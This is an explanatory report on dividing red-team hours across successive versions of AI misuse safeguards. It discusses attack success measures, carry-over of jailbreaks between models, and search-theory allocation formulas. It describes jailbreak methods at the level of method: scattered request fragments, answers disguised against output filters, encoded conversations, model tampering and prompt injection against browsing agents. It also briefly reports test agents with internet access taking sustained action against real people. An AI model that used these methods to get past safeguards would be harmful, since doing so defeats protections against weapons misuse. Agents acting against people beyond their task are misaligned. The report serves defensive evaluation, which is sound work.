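# Prioritising red-team effort across successive stages of defence development

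## The planning problem and its basic terms

A red team is a group of people or programs that attacks a system with its owner's permission, in order to find flaws before real attackers do. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. American planners kept the colours during the Cold War, and the US National Security Agency brought the practice to computer security in the 1980s. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now use red teams to check their defences. A defence, or safeguard, is any measure meant to stop misuse or subversion of a system, such as training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests or a filter that blocks dangerous answers.

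A red team most often produces a flaw, meaning a working attack that someone else can repeat. Another group usually fixes it. At Microsoft, for example, the red team only identifies risks and the product teams develop the fixes, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). A red team can also produce a measure of effort, such as the hours a skilled attacker needed to get through. Managers use both to judge whether the system is fit for release.

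The planning problem arises because a red team has limited hours and the defence it tests keeps changing. When developers repair a weakness and ship a new version, part of what the team learned stops being true. Working on today's flaws also leaves less time for the flaws that will matter once the easier ones are gone.

### An assistant with three successive defences

A developer might protect an assistant first with refusal training alone, then with separate filters on inputs and outputs, and then with one filter that reads the whole exchange. This example follows the history of Constitutional Classifiers, the filters Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

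When refusal training is the only defence, safety depends entirely on the model's own behaviour. A red team can test whether the model complies when a request is reworded or approached slowly over a long conversation. It often does. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 86% success rate for jailbreak attempts against a model with no filters.

The separate filters, one checking the user's message and the other the model's answer, cut that figure to 4.4%. The red team now has more to test: each filter alone, the two together, and the gap between them. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing safeguards both separately and together, because a strong one can hide a weakness in another. In this case the gap mattered most. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes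 two kinds of attack that got through. One scattered a harmful request across harmless-looking pieces, and the other disguised the answer, sometimes so that it made sense only when read with the question.

The exchange filter replaced the pair and evaluates each answer in the context of what the user asked. A red team can rerun the old attacks against it and then look for new ones built around its design.

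Flaws were only part of the reason for the change. Anthropic reports that the separate filters raised computing costs by 23.7% and made the assistant refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. The exchange filter was more robust but cost 50% more to run than the filters it replaced, so Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade, in which a lightweight first check screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a filter that uses more compute. Their final version uses the model's internal activations for the first check. The underlying model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5. A red team therefore has to plan for new versions that are unrelated to its own findings.

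### Stages, attack classes and adaptive attacks

A stage is a period in which one version of the defence is stable enough to test. It ends when a changed version replaces that one. For example, the separate-filter stage ends on the day the exchange filter takes over.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. For example, a fictional framing might draw out an answer the model would refuse if asked plainly. A jailbreak is universal if one strategy works across most requests in a harmful domain, which matters because a real project to cause harm requires many answers. Cunningham and colleagues gave their red-teamers eight target questions and asked for a single strategy that would get the model to answer all of them.

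An attack class is a family of attacks that exploit the same weakness and that one repair could stop. For example, disguised answers that make sense only alongside the question form a class, because they all rely on an output filter that never receives the question. It is often better to plan around classes than single attacks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how US and UK government testers found a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful conversations to escape detection. The company rebuilt its safeguard architecture to address the whole class instead of patching only that exploit.

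An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces. For example, an attacker who knows that an output filter checks answers without seeing the questions might disguise the answer. The idea comes from research on image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, and adds that if the defence changes after an evaluation, the attack has to take account of the new version. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains that researchers tuned existing attacks against existing defences, so those attacks may well fail against a new defence that is no stronger. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which draws on Google's experience with its Gemini models, likewise treats non-adaptive attacks as useful for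 little more than a baseline.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to test early. Rerunning a library of old jailbreaks on the exchange filter takes little effort, but it will probably make the filter look more robust than it is. On the strict 2018 definition, nobody can build an adaptive attack on a filter until its design is settled.

### Three measures of how well a defence holds

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its stated goal. If 44 of 1,000 attempts get a harmful answer past the filters, the rate is 4.4%. The rate depends heavily on who is counted as an attacker and how they attack. Wang and colleagues point out that a red team that makes one successful attempt and stops will report an attack success rate of 100%. If the same team adds 99 failed attempts, it will report 1%, though the model and its flaw are the same. *Comparison requires valid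 measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for comparing such rates. The underlying quantities must be alike (the same sort of attacker, goals and rule for counting a success), and each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity. A rate based on the best of many tries per question is not comparable with one based on single tries.

Discovery time is the number of working hours a red team needs to find an attack that meets a stated standard. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compares two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known universal jailbreak against one, while the other took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

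Discovery rate is the number of flaws found per unit of effort, such as two flaws in 226,000 queries. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts only unique, validated flaws, which is sensible because a program could otherwise raise its score by finding the same flaw repeatedly.

Cunningham and colleagues report discovery time and discovery rate for four versions of their defence. They count a flaw as high-risk if one attack gets the defended model to answer more than five of the eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

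| Version | Queries | High-risk flaws | Flaws per 1,000 queries | Reported discovery time | Computing cost (separate filters = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.01871 | 27 hours, mean of the four attacks that answered all eight questions | 100 |
| Exchange filter | 226,000 | 2 | 0.00885 | 100 hours, for the one attack that answered all eight | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.00878 | 33 hours, mean of high-risk flaws | 27.8 |
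| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.00505 | 30 hours, for the only flaw | 3.5 |

The rates fall steadily, but the counts behind them are very small. If the separate filters and the exchange filter were equally weak, and each query were an independent try, a split of the 15 flaws at least as favourable to the exchange filter as 13 to 2 would still occur about one time in four. The design gives a good reason to expect the improvement, but these counts alone could not establish it.

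The discovery times are harder still to compare, because they average over different sets of attacks and leave out everyone who tried and failed. The single flaw found in the final version took its finder 30 hours, but red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on that version in total. A budget of 30 hours would therefore almost certainly be too small to find another flaw.

None of the three measures records how much harm a flaw would allow. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions under two attacks of the kind that had beaten the separate filters. Its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. An attacker who gets through this way is using a much weaker model, at least for now. The gap between the two scores led the researchers to expect that attackers could find versions that weaken the model less, so a crude attack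 today may develop into a serious one.

### Three reasons to test, and the plans they call for

Red teams have different goals, so a plan that suits one may not suit another. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the institute's purpose as both informing governments about risk and helping developers strengthen their systems.

If the aim is to find flaws for repair, the team should test where flaws are likely and use as much help as it can get. Anthropic, for example, gave government testers details of its safeguard architecture, live scores from the filters, prototypes of filters not yet in use and unprotected versions of the model. Once engineers understand an attack class, further examples are worth little and the team should move on to another class.

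A team measuring robustness, rather than hunting for flaws, has to keep its methods the same from one version to the next and cannot abandon a target because it has become boring. Hours in which it finds nothing still count as data. Hours spent with insider help, such as access to the filter's scores, presumably understate how long an outsider would need. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the team's make-up, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and access to tools among the factors that can significantly change a result. Even careful work does not always hold conditions constant. Cunningham and colleagues changed the target questions and the reward scheme between the exchange filter and the cascade, and the filters they compared guarded different models, though they doubt that the difference in models matters much.

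A release decision needs a standard fixed in advance and a test of the whole defence as users will encounter it. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to begin by stating what their safeguards must achieve, and to plan regular reassessments before anyone declares the evidence sufficient. In UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the red team also estimates how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, testing components separately where a joint test is impractical. A risk model then converts the combined estimate into an expected level of misuse, which managers can compare with a threshold.

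CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, observes that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. A universal jailbreak found with little effort may be enough to decide against release, while a long run of failed attacks supports release only as far as one trusts the people who attempted them. Participants in the reward programme found no attack that got the cascade to answer all eight questions in the required detail. However, Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

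### How to divide the hours

A team with a fixed number of hours needs to decide how to divide them among attack classes and stages, and to determine which findings about a later defence it can get now. The answers depend on each other, because hours set aside for a future filter are useful only if the team can test something that resembles it. They also depend on carry-over, the probability that a finding made on the present version still holds for a later one.

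Always attacking the weakest component can waste effort on flaws that a planned redesign will remove. For example, if the assistant is in its separate-filter stage and the developer has committed to an exchange filter in a month's time, the output filter is the easiest target and will yield the most flaws per hour. The first few are valuable because they reveal the class of flaw and confirm that the redesign is needed. After that, the team is collecting variations on a weakness that the new filter should largely remove, and engineers may be patching a component they are about to throw away.

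The rule of always attacking the weakest point also neglects attacks that do not work yet. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a small model may be unable to decode a request in an elaborate encoding, so testing it for such attacks would probably waste resources. This advice is sound for that model, but a larger successor may be able to decode the request. UK AISI warns that a more capable system can be easier to attack if it can decode requests that a weaker monitoring model cannot. A team that follows the rule will not test these attacks until an upgrade has made them dangerous.

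If the team instead saves its hours for the next version, people will be using the assistant in the meantime, and only the present filters can stop an attacker from getting a harmful answer. The system that fell in 10 minutes fell to a jailbreak that was already public, the sort of flaw that a team busy with next year's design would miss. Plans for the next version also change. The exchange filter seemed likely to replace the separate filters until its running costs led the developers to adopt the cascade. The cascade still judged answers together with questions, so some of the work spent attacking the exchange filter would still have been useful, but any finding that depended on the filter examining every exchange in full would have needed retesting.

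## Which attacks on future defences can be tested now

An early finding is useful only if it is still true when the new defence arrives. The chance that it will be, its carry-over, depends on both the finding and the change. Suppose a red team discovers that the output filter misses disguised answers because it never receives the question. The carry-over is close to zero if the developer's next step is the exchange filter, and close to one if it is a new model behind the same two filters. A finding about the model, such as that it stops refusing over a long conversation, will still be true after a new filter is added, although that filter may catch the answer. It may not be true of a new model.

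Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how well jailbreaks carry over from one model to a close relative. They started from 75 small language models, three trained on each of 25 collections of text and differing only in random seed. They made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in a different order, and tried 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each on all 150 versions. Prompts that got past one version's refusals at least 90% of the time also reached that rate on a second version in 75.0% of cases when the two differed only in the order of their safety training, and in 60.9% when the second came from a different training run on the same text.

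The carry-over figures depend on what counts as "still holding". The 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked 99.4% as often on a related model with reshuffled safety training, and 93.1% as often on a model from a new training run. Many of the prompts that fell below 90% were presumably still good attacks. A team that wants to use carry-over in its plans needs to decide first what counts as holding.

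The ranking of attacks carried over much less well. Chang and colleagues compared 91 jailbreak templates, which are wordings that can each be used with many different requests. The most effective template on one model was also the most effective on its closest relative in 67% of pairs, but this fell to 27% after a new training run. A red team can expect the next model to share many of the present model's weaknesses, but the most effective attack may not remain the same. Carry-over between versions of a real product may well be lower, because the largest models in the experiment had one billion parameters and their versions differed only by chance, whereas developers change products deliberately, often in response to attacks the red team reported.

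The attacks a later defence will face fall into four groups. Some already work and will continue to work. Some would work now, but nobody needs them because an easier attack exists. Others target a component that nobody has built yet, and the rest need a more capable attacker than exists today. A red team can learn something about each group now, but each requires different tests based on different assumptions.

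### Attacks that already work

If an attacker can persuade a model over a long conversation to comply with requests it should refuse, the model will still have that weakness after the developer puts filters around it. The attacker will then also need a way past the filters, but will already have the part of the attack that works on the model. The team can test that part now by running it on the current model. This assumes only that the developer will leave the weakness in place.

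UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* shows that an old weakness persists behind a newer defence. It describes an automated method for getting past the filters that guard Claude and GPT-5. To overcome the model's own refusals, the testers used a basic jailbreak that a person had found. They note that such jailbreaks are much easier to develop than attacks on the filters.

A team with access to successive versions can also measure carry-over by rerunning each finding on the next version. Before OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, more than 100 external red-teamers had several months of such access, to snapshots of the model at different stages of training and safety work, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

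### Attacks that nobody needs yet

When refusals are a model's only defence, an attacker could split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces and have the model put them together. Few people will bother, because rewording the request gets the same answer in minutes. Once filters block the reworded request, splitting it becomes worth the effort.

A red team can start testing attacks on a future defence sooner by ruling out the easier attacks. Its manager might stop counting reworded requests as successes and reward only attacks that would also get past a simple filter. This works only if the manager can guess what the future filter will stop. If that filter also catches requests split into scattered pieces, the team will have largely wasted the time it spent on them.

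Testing one component alone serves much the same purpose. By switching off the model's refusals, the team can attack the filters directly and find weaknesses that the refusals used to hide. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company disabled certain protections so that UK AISI could probe the parts of its system. This approach assumes that a component behaves the same alone as it does alongside the others.

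Some components hardly operate until the rest have failed, so an ordinary exercise barely tests them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) considers a developer that patches newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours. A red-teamer who finds a jailbreak can use it for a list of prepared requests before the patch arrives, while a real attacker, who has other work to do between questions, might manage only a few. If red-teamers rarely find jailbreaks, the exercise also barely tests the patching process. The paper proposes testing patching separately. The developer makes several variations of a known jailbreak, gives them to different red-teamers, and watches how well the patches keep up.

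Attackers may also hold a strong jailbreak back on purpose. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* models someone who can use one now or save it for a more capable model. The chance that it still works halves every h months, and the value of misusing a model, which starts at one unit, grows by another unit every τ months. The expected value of waiting Δ months is then

U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ),

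which is greatest at Δ = h/ln 2 − τ, or at zero if that number is negative. With τ at 4.3 months, the essay's figure for the doubling time of AI capability, waiting pays if the jailbreak's half-life is longer than about three months. A jailbreak with a half-life of a year is best kept for 13 months. The model is very simple, and the essay offers no direct evidence that anyone is stockpiling jailbreaks, though its author thinks it reasonably likely. If it is even partly right, the attacks in public use are a poor sample of those that exist, and a red team that copies its targets from them will prepare for the wrong ones.

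### Attacks on a component that does not exist yet

The exchange filter may exist only as a plan while the separate filters are in service. The red team can still attack a prototype, such as an ordinary language model instructed to judge each answer together with its question. The results are useful to the extent that the prototype and the finished filter share the feature the attack exploits.

Weaknesses that follow from a defence's design are the most likely to last. If a prototype filter misses harm that builds up over several exchanges because it checks one exchange at a time, the finished filter will probably miss it too, unless the developer lets it check several exchanges together. A particular wording that gets past the prototype is much weaker evidence that the finished filter will fail. Chang and colleagues found that two training runs on the same data can produce models with noticeably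 different weak points, and there is little reason to expect filters to be more consistent, since they are often language models themselves.

Outside researchers rarely see a company's prototypes, so they may have to build their own. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built and red-teamed an open set of layered safeguards because few people had publicly tested the kind of defences that Anthropic and OpenAI use. Relying on such a stand-in requires the further assumption that the company solved the problem in a similar way.

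### Attacks that need a stronger attacker

A future attacker may have better AI tools, more patience or more skill than anyone on the red team. To imitate such an attacker, the developer can give the team things a real attacker lacks, such as the filter's scores, its design documents or the ability to alter the model. The developer hopes this help will lead the team to the same attacks a stronger outsider would find unaided.

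Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested a strong form of this idea, taken from safety engineering, where designers make a building withstand several times its expected load. They attacked 65 versions of a Llama model that had undergone "unlearning", training meant to remove hazardous knowledge of biology. Five of their attacks changed only the model's input, and six tampered with its weights or internal activations. The better of two fine-tuning attacks, which briefly retrain the model on a small number of examples, matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. UK AISI then supplied private input attacks that most of the researchers had never seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat those on 60 models.

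A defence that withstands fine-tuning will therefore probably withstand input attacks that nobody has thought of yet, but hardly any defence withstands fine-tuning. Against the six of eight unlearning methods that left the model reasonably fluent, the best input attack raised scores on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology to between 28% and 39%, while tampering raised them to between 57% and 71%. Guessing gives about 25%, and the original model scored 70%. The method that held up best against input attacks, at 28%, reached 66% under tampering, while another method reached only 57%. A manager who chose a defence on the tampering results alone might therefore pick the wrong one for a product whose weights attackers cannot modify. The results are more useful in combination. When Che and colleagues added tampering attacks to a prediction of the worst input attack, the correlation improved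 from 0.77 to 0.83.

A red team could also estimate the effect of a stronger future AI attacker by setting today's best model against a weaker target and extrapolating from the gap in capability. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends* (2025) reports more than 600 pairings in which one language model tried to jailbreak another. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The estimate may not carry over to a different set of safeguards, however. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks, and credits improvements in resistance to engineering investment.

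OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes automated red-teaming of an agent that browses the web for its user and can encounter malicious instructions hidden in a page or email. OpenAI trained a language model to look for such attacks and let it see the agent's reasoning, which outsiders cannot. The model found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. This automated attacker should get stronger as OpenAI's models improve.

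A red team can imitate attackers only up to a certain strength. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), which covers theft of model weights and sabotage at AI companies, states that no commercial service can fully simulate a highly resourced nation-state. It adds that organisations often give their testers too few resources or restrict what they may attack, and can end up with a false sense of security.

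Testing with realistic tools can put people outside the test at risk. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes cyber tests in which AI agents had internet access because an attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests until it had tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring.

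### The access that government testers received

The fullest public account of such help is Anthropic's, from September 2025, which describes its work with UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both bodies tested several versions of Constitutional Classifiers before release and kept testing them afterwards. Anthropic gave them five kinds of access, and the table shows which groups of future attacks each kind helps to test.

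| What Anthropic provided | What testers could do with it | Future attacks it helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes of safeguards | Attack and help improve filters before they went live | Attacks on components still in development |
| Configurations from completely unprotected to fully protected | Develop an attack on a weak version, then refine it against stronger ones | Attacks that nobody needs yet |
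| "Helpful-only" models, which do not refuse | Score harmful answers precisely and measure what the model can do | Attacks on the filters alone |
| Safeguard designs, known vulnerabilities, internal safeguards reports and detailed content rules | Choose promising targets instead of searching blindly | Attacks that need a stronger attacker |
| Live classifier scores | See whether a small change brought an attack closer to success | Attacks that need a stronger attacker |

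Testing a range of configurations helps because when a fully protected system blocks every attempt, a tester can't distinguish a nearly successful attack from a hopeless one. The tester can instead start with the unprotected model and find an approach that produces a useful answer, then add one filter at a time and change whatever parts of the attack it catches. Each step gives some sign of progress. The drawback is that working through weaker versions may influence the final attack, and a team that began with the full system might have found a quite different one.

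OpenAI described a similar arrangement on the same day. UK AISI received prototypes, helpful-only models and the company's internal rules on biological misuse. It could read the reasoning of the models that monitor users, and OpenAI switched off the system that bans accounts. From May to August 2025, UK AISI repeatedly attacked a prototype, and OpenAI strengthened it between attacks. UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. It confirmed that both companies had given it non-public tools and safeguard details, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, confirmed CAISI's part.

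These arrangements are voluntary, and a government can interrupt them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a letter from UK AISI's director saying that no organisation outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 when it came out in September 2026. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US officials had checked them, as Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*. In October, Britain's AI minister announced that the institute would keep its early access, but he was cautious about how long this would last. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* adds that the institute's tests by then included Google's Gemini 4 Argon. An outside team that reserves time for a company's next prototype should have other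 work planned in case the prototype does not arrive.

### What extra access reveals about real attackers

A flaw that testers find with extra access is real, and an outsider could in principle find it too, though the test doesn't measure how long that would take. OpenAI points out that real attackers would not have the tools, documents or accounts exempt from bans that UK AISI had, and that some of the failures would be much harder for them to reach.

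Boundary Point Jailbreaking illustrates the gap between the work of inventing an attack and the cost of running it. UK AISI spent months developing the method and used accounts that were exempt from bans when attacking OpenAI's filter. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. Once the method existed, a run against Anthropic's filters cost about $330 and one against OpenAI's about $210. Those prices indicate what an attack might cost after someone has published or sold it, and they exclude the work of inventing it.

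A team can narrow the uncertainty by recording how noticeable its work would have been. Towards the end of the OpenAI collaboration, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack and triggered many warnings, so an ordinary account would probably have been banned first. The manager could also give a second team the same task without the extra access and compare how long each team takes to find an attack. Even the second team would differ from real attackers in skill, resources and motivation, as Wang and colleagues caution, and the model might behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

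### The argument for early testing

The argument for spending red-team hours now on a future defence requires four premises to be true: the weakness will persist, the present system exhibits it, testers can recognise the result, and early knowledge will change the design. If each were 80% likely and independent, the chance that all four are true would be only 41%.

Attack classes are more likely than individual attacks to keep working against later versions. Wang and colleagues observe that the more difficult single-message attacks seem to be isolated faults that developers can patch quickly, so they may be gone before the next version ships. This is a good reason not to stockpile individual attacks. However, the same researchers note that models trained to resist single-message jailbreaks remain highly vulnerable to attacks that unfold over a conversation. Davies reports that UK AISI could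 still jailbreak every frontier system it had tested, and OpenAI considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully solved. Early testing should therefore aim to learn which classes will last.

A weakness may be impossible to test in the present system because the relevant component or capability is missing. Sometimes the team should wait for it, but in other cases a prototype or extra access can supply what is missing, much as cryptographers attack weakened versions of a cipher to learn about the full one. The substitute may have faults of its own, so the team needs to find the cause of each flaw and check that the real component will share it.

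Automated judges can overstate how often attacks succeed. Chang and colleagues measured an average jailbreak success rate of 52.8% with an automated judge, but a human audit lowered the estimate to 27.8%. An error of that size could make a safe prototype look unsafe. The study's main comparison still held when two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, which suggests that a flawed judge can be good enough to compare versions. To measure absolute success rates, a team needs human checks. It also needs a clear idea of what a full answer looks like, which a helpful-only model can provide.

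Learning of a flaw early may not change what the developer builds. CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent after its release, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. If repairs are that quick, a team could reasonably leave such flaws until after release, provided that the harm in the meantime is tolerable. Other findings require a different architecture. UK AISI concluded from Boundary Point Jailbreaking that better filters on single exchanges might not be enough, and recommended monitoring for suspicious patterns across many exchanges. A developer would want to know this before spending months on another single-exchange filter. Time set aside for testing future defences is best spent looking for such findings.

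### Two mistakes in reading early results

A failed attack today does not prove safety tomorrow, because the failure may be bad luck. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports an experiment with ten independent answers to each jailbreak prompt. For nearly one prompt in five, the scores ranged from the minimum to the maximum. A team that tried such a prompt once could easily have ruled it out. Repeating an attack reduces this risk only gradually, since one that works on 20% of tries will still fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time.

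An attack can also fail because it lacks a part that someone will add later. CAISI at first thought that the two flaws it had found in ChatGPT Agent were useless to an attacker because other protections blocked them. Further work showed that combining the flaws with a method for hijacking the agent got past those protections about half the time. A red team should record its near misses and return to them when the system changes or a new technique appears.

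The opposite mistake is to treat a successful attack as a lasting discovery when it depends on a feature that will soon be removed. Disguised answers, for example, depend on the output filter never receiving the question. The team can check by changing only that feature and running the attack again, in this case by giving the filter both the question and the answer. Test conditions need the same check. An attack that takes hundreds of thousands of queries from an account that nobody will ban may fail on an ordinary account, even if the developer never changes the filter.

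## Mathematical models of dividing and timing effort

A red team that knows roughly which weaknesses will last still has to decide how many hours to give each one, and when. The oldest mathematics for this comes from the hunt for submarines in the Second World War, when a US Navy research group had to divide limited search time over large areas of sea. The mathematician Bernard Koopman wrote up the group's results in a confidential report in 1946, and *The Theory of Search* (Koopman, 1957) reworks one chapter of it. According to *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (Hong, 2023), the US Coast Guard still plans rescues with software built on the same theory.

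### Dividing a fixed number of hours

A ship that searches at random has a small chance of spotting its target on each short stretch of its track. Engler (1970), in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*, multiplies together the chances of missing on every stretch and gets a detection probability of 1 − exp(−C), where C is the area the ship has swept divided by the area it is searching. The same formula fits a red team if every hour spent on an attack class is equally likely to turn up a flaw that is there. With λ as the rate of discovery per hour, the chance of having found the flaw after t hours is

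1 − exp(−λt).

If λ is 0.05, 14 hours give a 50% chance of success, and another 14 raise it only to 75%. Later hours add less because they matter only if the earlier ones failed.

Each class also has a weight w, which is the probability that it contains a serious flaw multiplied by the value of finding it. The team wants to make the sum of w(1 − exp(−λt)) over all classes as large as it can within its budget. One more hour on a class adds about

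wλ·exp(−λt)

to that sum. If this figure is higher for one class than for another, the team gains by moving time towards the higher one. At the best split it is therefore equal across all the classes that receive time, and a class gets no time at all if even its first hour would add less. Hong describes a more general theorem, which Lawrence Stone published in 1975, and explains the figure as a rate of return. The planner puts each hour wherever the return is highest, which lowers the return there, and continues until the hours run out.

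Suppose a team has 100 hours and believes that a new version contains one serious flaw. It thinks the flaw is in class A with probability 0.6, in class B with probability 0.3, and otherwise somewhere that nobody has listed. Finding it is worth one unit wherever it is, so the weights are 0.6 and 0.3. Class A is easier to search, with λ at 0.05 per hour against 0.02 for B. (All these numbers are invented.) The best split satisfies

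0.6 × 0.05 × exp(−0.05·t_A) = 0.3 × 0.02 × exp(−0.02·(100 − t_A)).

Taking logarithms gives 0.07·t_A = 2 + ln 5, so the team should spend about 52 hours on A and 48 on B.

The order of the hours also matters, in case someone cuts the budget. The first hour on A is worth five times the first hour on B, and each further hour is worth more on A until A has had 32 hours, so a team with only 30 hours should spend them all on A. After 32 hours, the team should spend two of every seven hours on A and the other five on B.

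An even split does almost as well as the best plan, finding the flaw with probability 0.7404 rather than 0.7406. Spending all 100 hours on A gives only 0.596, because by the end the team is searching a class where it would almost certainly have found the flaw already if it were there.

Engler reports Koopman's result that if the search fails and the manager grants more hours, the team should divide the new total exactly as if it had known that total from the start. Of 50 extra hours, for example, A gets 14 and B gets 36. Failure makes a flaw in A less likely, but the falling rate of return already accounts for that.

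### Counting later stages

The simplest way to credit findings that will still be useful after the present version is to multiply a class's weight by the number of stages in which a finding would be useful, counting each later stage as the probability that the finding carries over to it. If class B has a weight of 0.3 and matters for three stages, and its findings carry over to each of the two later stages with probability 0.5, its weight becomes 0.3 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.6.

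| Assumption | Weight of A | Weight of B | Hours on A | Hours on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both classes matter for one stage | 0.6 | 0.3 | 52 | 48 |
| B matters for three stages, with certain carry-over | 0.6 | 0.9 | 36 | 64 |
| B matters for three stages, with carry-over of 0.5 to each later one | 0.6 | 0.6 | 42 | 58 |
| B matters for three stages, with carry-over of 0.5 to the next and 0.25 to the last | 0.6 | 0.525 | 44 | 56 |

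Tripling B's weight moves only 16 hours, because the logarithm in the solution dampens the effect of changes in the weights. The split is therefore less sensitive to errors in carry-over, which nobody will know to within ten percentage points. If B matters for three stages but the team uses the one-stage split, it still gets about 97% of the greatest possible value, compared with about half if it spends all its hours on A, the weaker point.

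These weights include all the later benefits of finding a flaw early, which is correct only if the team cannot look for it again. The team will have new hours in the next stage and could leave B until then.

### Testing now or waiting

Suppose a test costs c whether the team runs it on the present version or the next one, and finds a flaw with probability q. Repair costs r1 now and r2 later, when more of the system depends on the faulty part. With probability p the early result carries over. If it doesn't, the team has to run the whole test again on the new version and pay the late price for any repair. The expected cost of waiting is

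c + q·r2,

and the expected cost of testing now is

c + p·q·r1 + (1 − p)·(c + q·r2).

Subtracting one from the other shows that the team should test now if

p·q·(r2 − r1) > (1 − p)·c.

The left side is the expected saving on repairs and the right side is the expected cost of repeating the test. Solving for p gives a threshold of c / (c + q·(r2 − r1)).

With c at 40 hours, q at 0.5, r1 at 20 hours and r2 at 200 hours, the carry-over threshold is 40/130, or about 0.31. If carry-over is 0.6, testing now takes 102 hours on average and waiting takes 140. If carry-over is 0.2, testing now takes 154 hours and waiting still takes 140. An early test can therefore be worthwhile even when its result will probably not last, if late repair takes many hours.

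The threshold depends on the gap between r1 and r2. The tenfold difference here is illustrative, and a developer would need to estimate it from its own repairs. If late repair took 30 hours instead of 200, the threshold would rise to 0.89. For flaws as quick to repair as the two in ChatGPT Agent, waiting will therefore usually take less time.

The rule also assumes that the developer spends r1 only when the finding carries over, but often the developer will not know in time whether it does. If it repairs every flaw at once, including those the redesign would have removed, the threshold becomes (c + q·r1) / (c + q·r2), or 0.36 in the example. The rule also requires a full retest. If the team could instead check the new version in 10 hours by testing only what had changed, the original threshold would fall from 0.31 to 0.10.

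Using one carry-over figure for both flaws and clean results is harder to defend. A redesign can introduce a weakness that the old version lacked, so a clean result will usually go out of date sooner than a finding of a flaw. Models of machine repair often assume that this does not happen. *When to test troubleshooting with postponed system test*, which deals with faults such as an empty printer cartridge, assigns separate costs to attempting each repair and checking whether a fault remains. It also assumes that neither repairing nor testing ever introduces a new fault, which developers cannot count on when they replace a safety filter.

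The rule's largest omission is the harm a flaw can do before the next version. If leaving the flaw in place until then would do damage equivalent to h hours of work, prompt repair avoids that damage whether or not the finding carries over. In the example, r1 + c/q is 100 hours, so if h exceeds 100 hours the team should test now even if carry-over is zero. The rule without h is therefore suitable only for systems that are not yet in use, or for flaws that attackers are unlikely to find before the next version.

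### Ordering tests when one failure blocks release

A developer preparing a release may have several tests to run, any one of which could block it. Once one fails, the developer doesn't need to run the others until it has dealt with the failure. The order that takes the least effort on average starts with the test that has the highest probability of failure per unit of effort.

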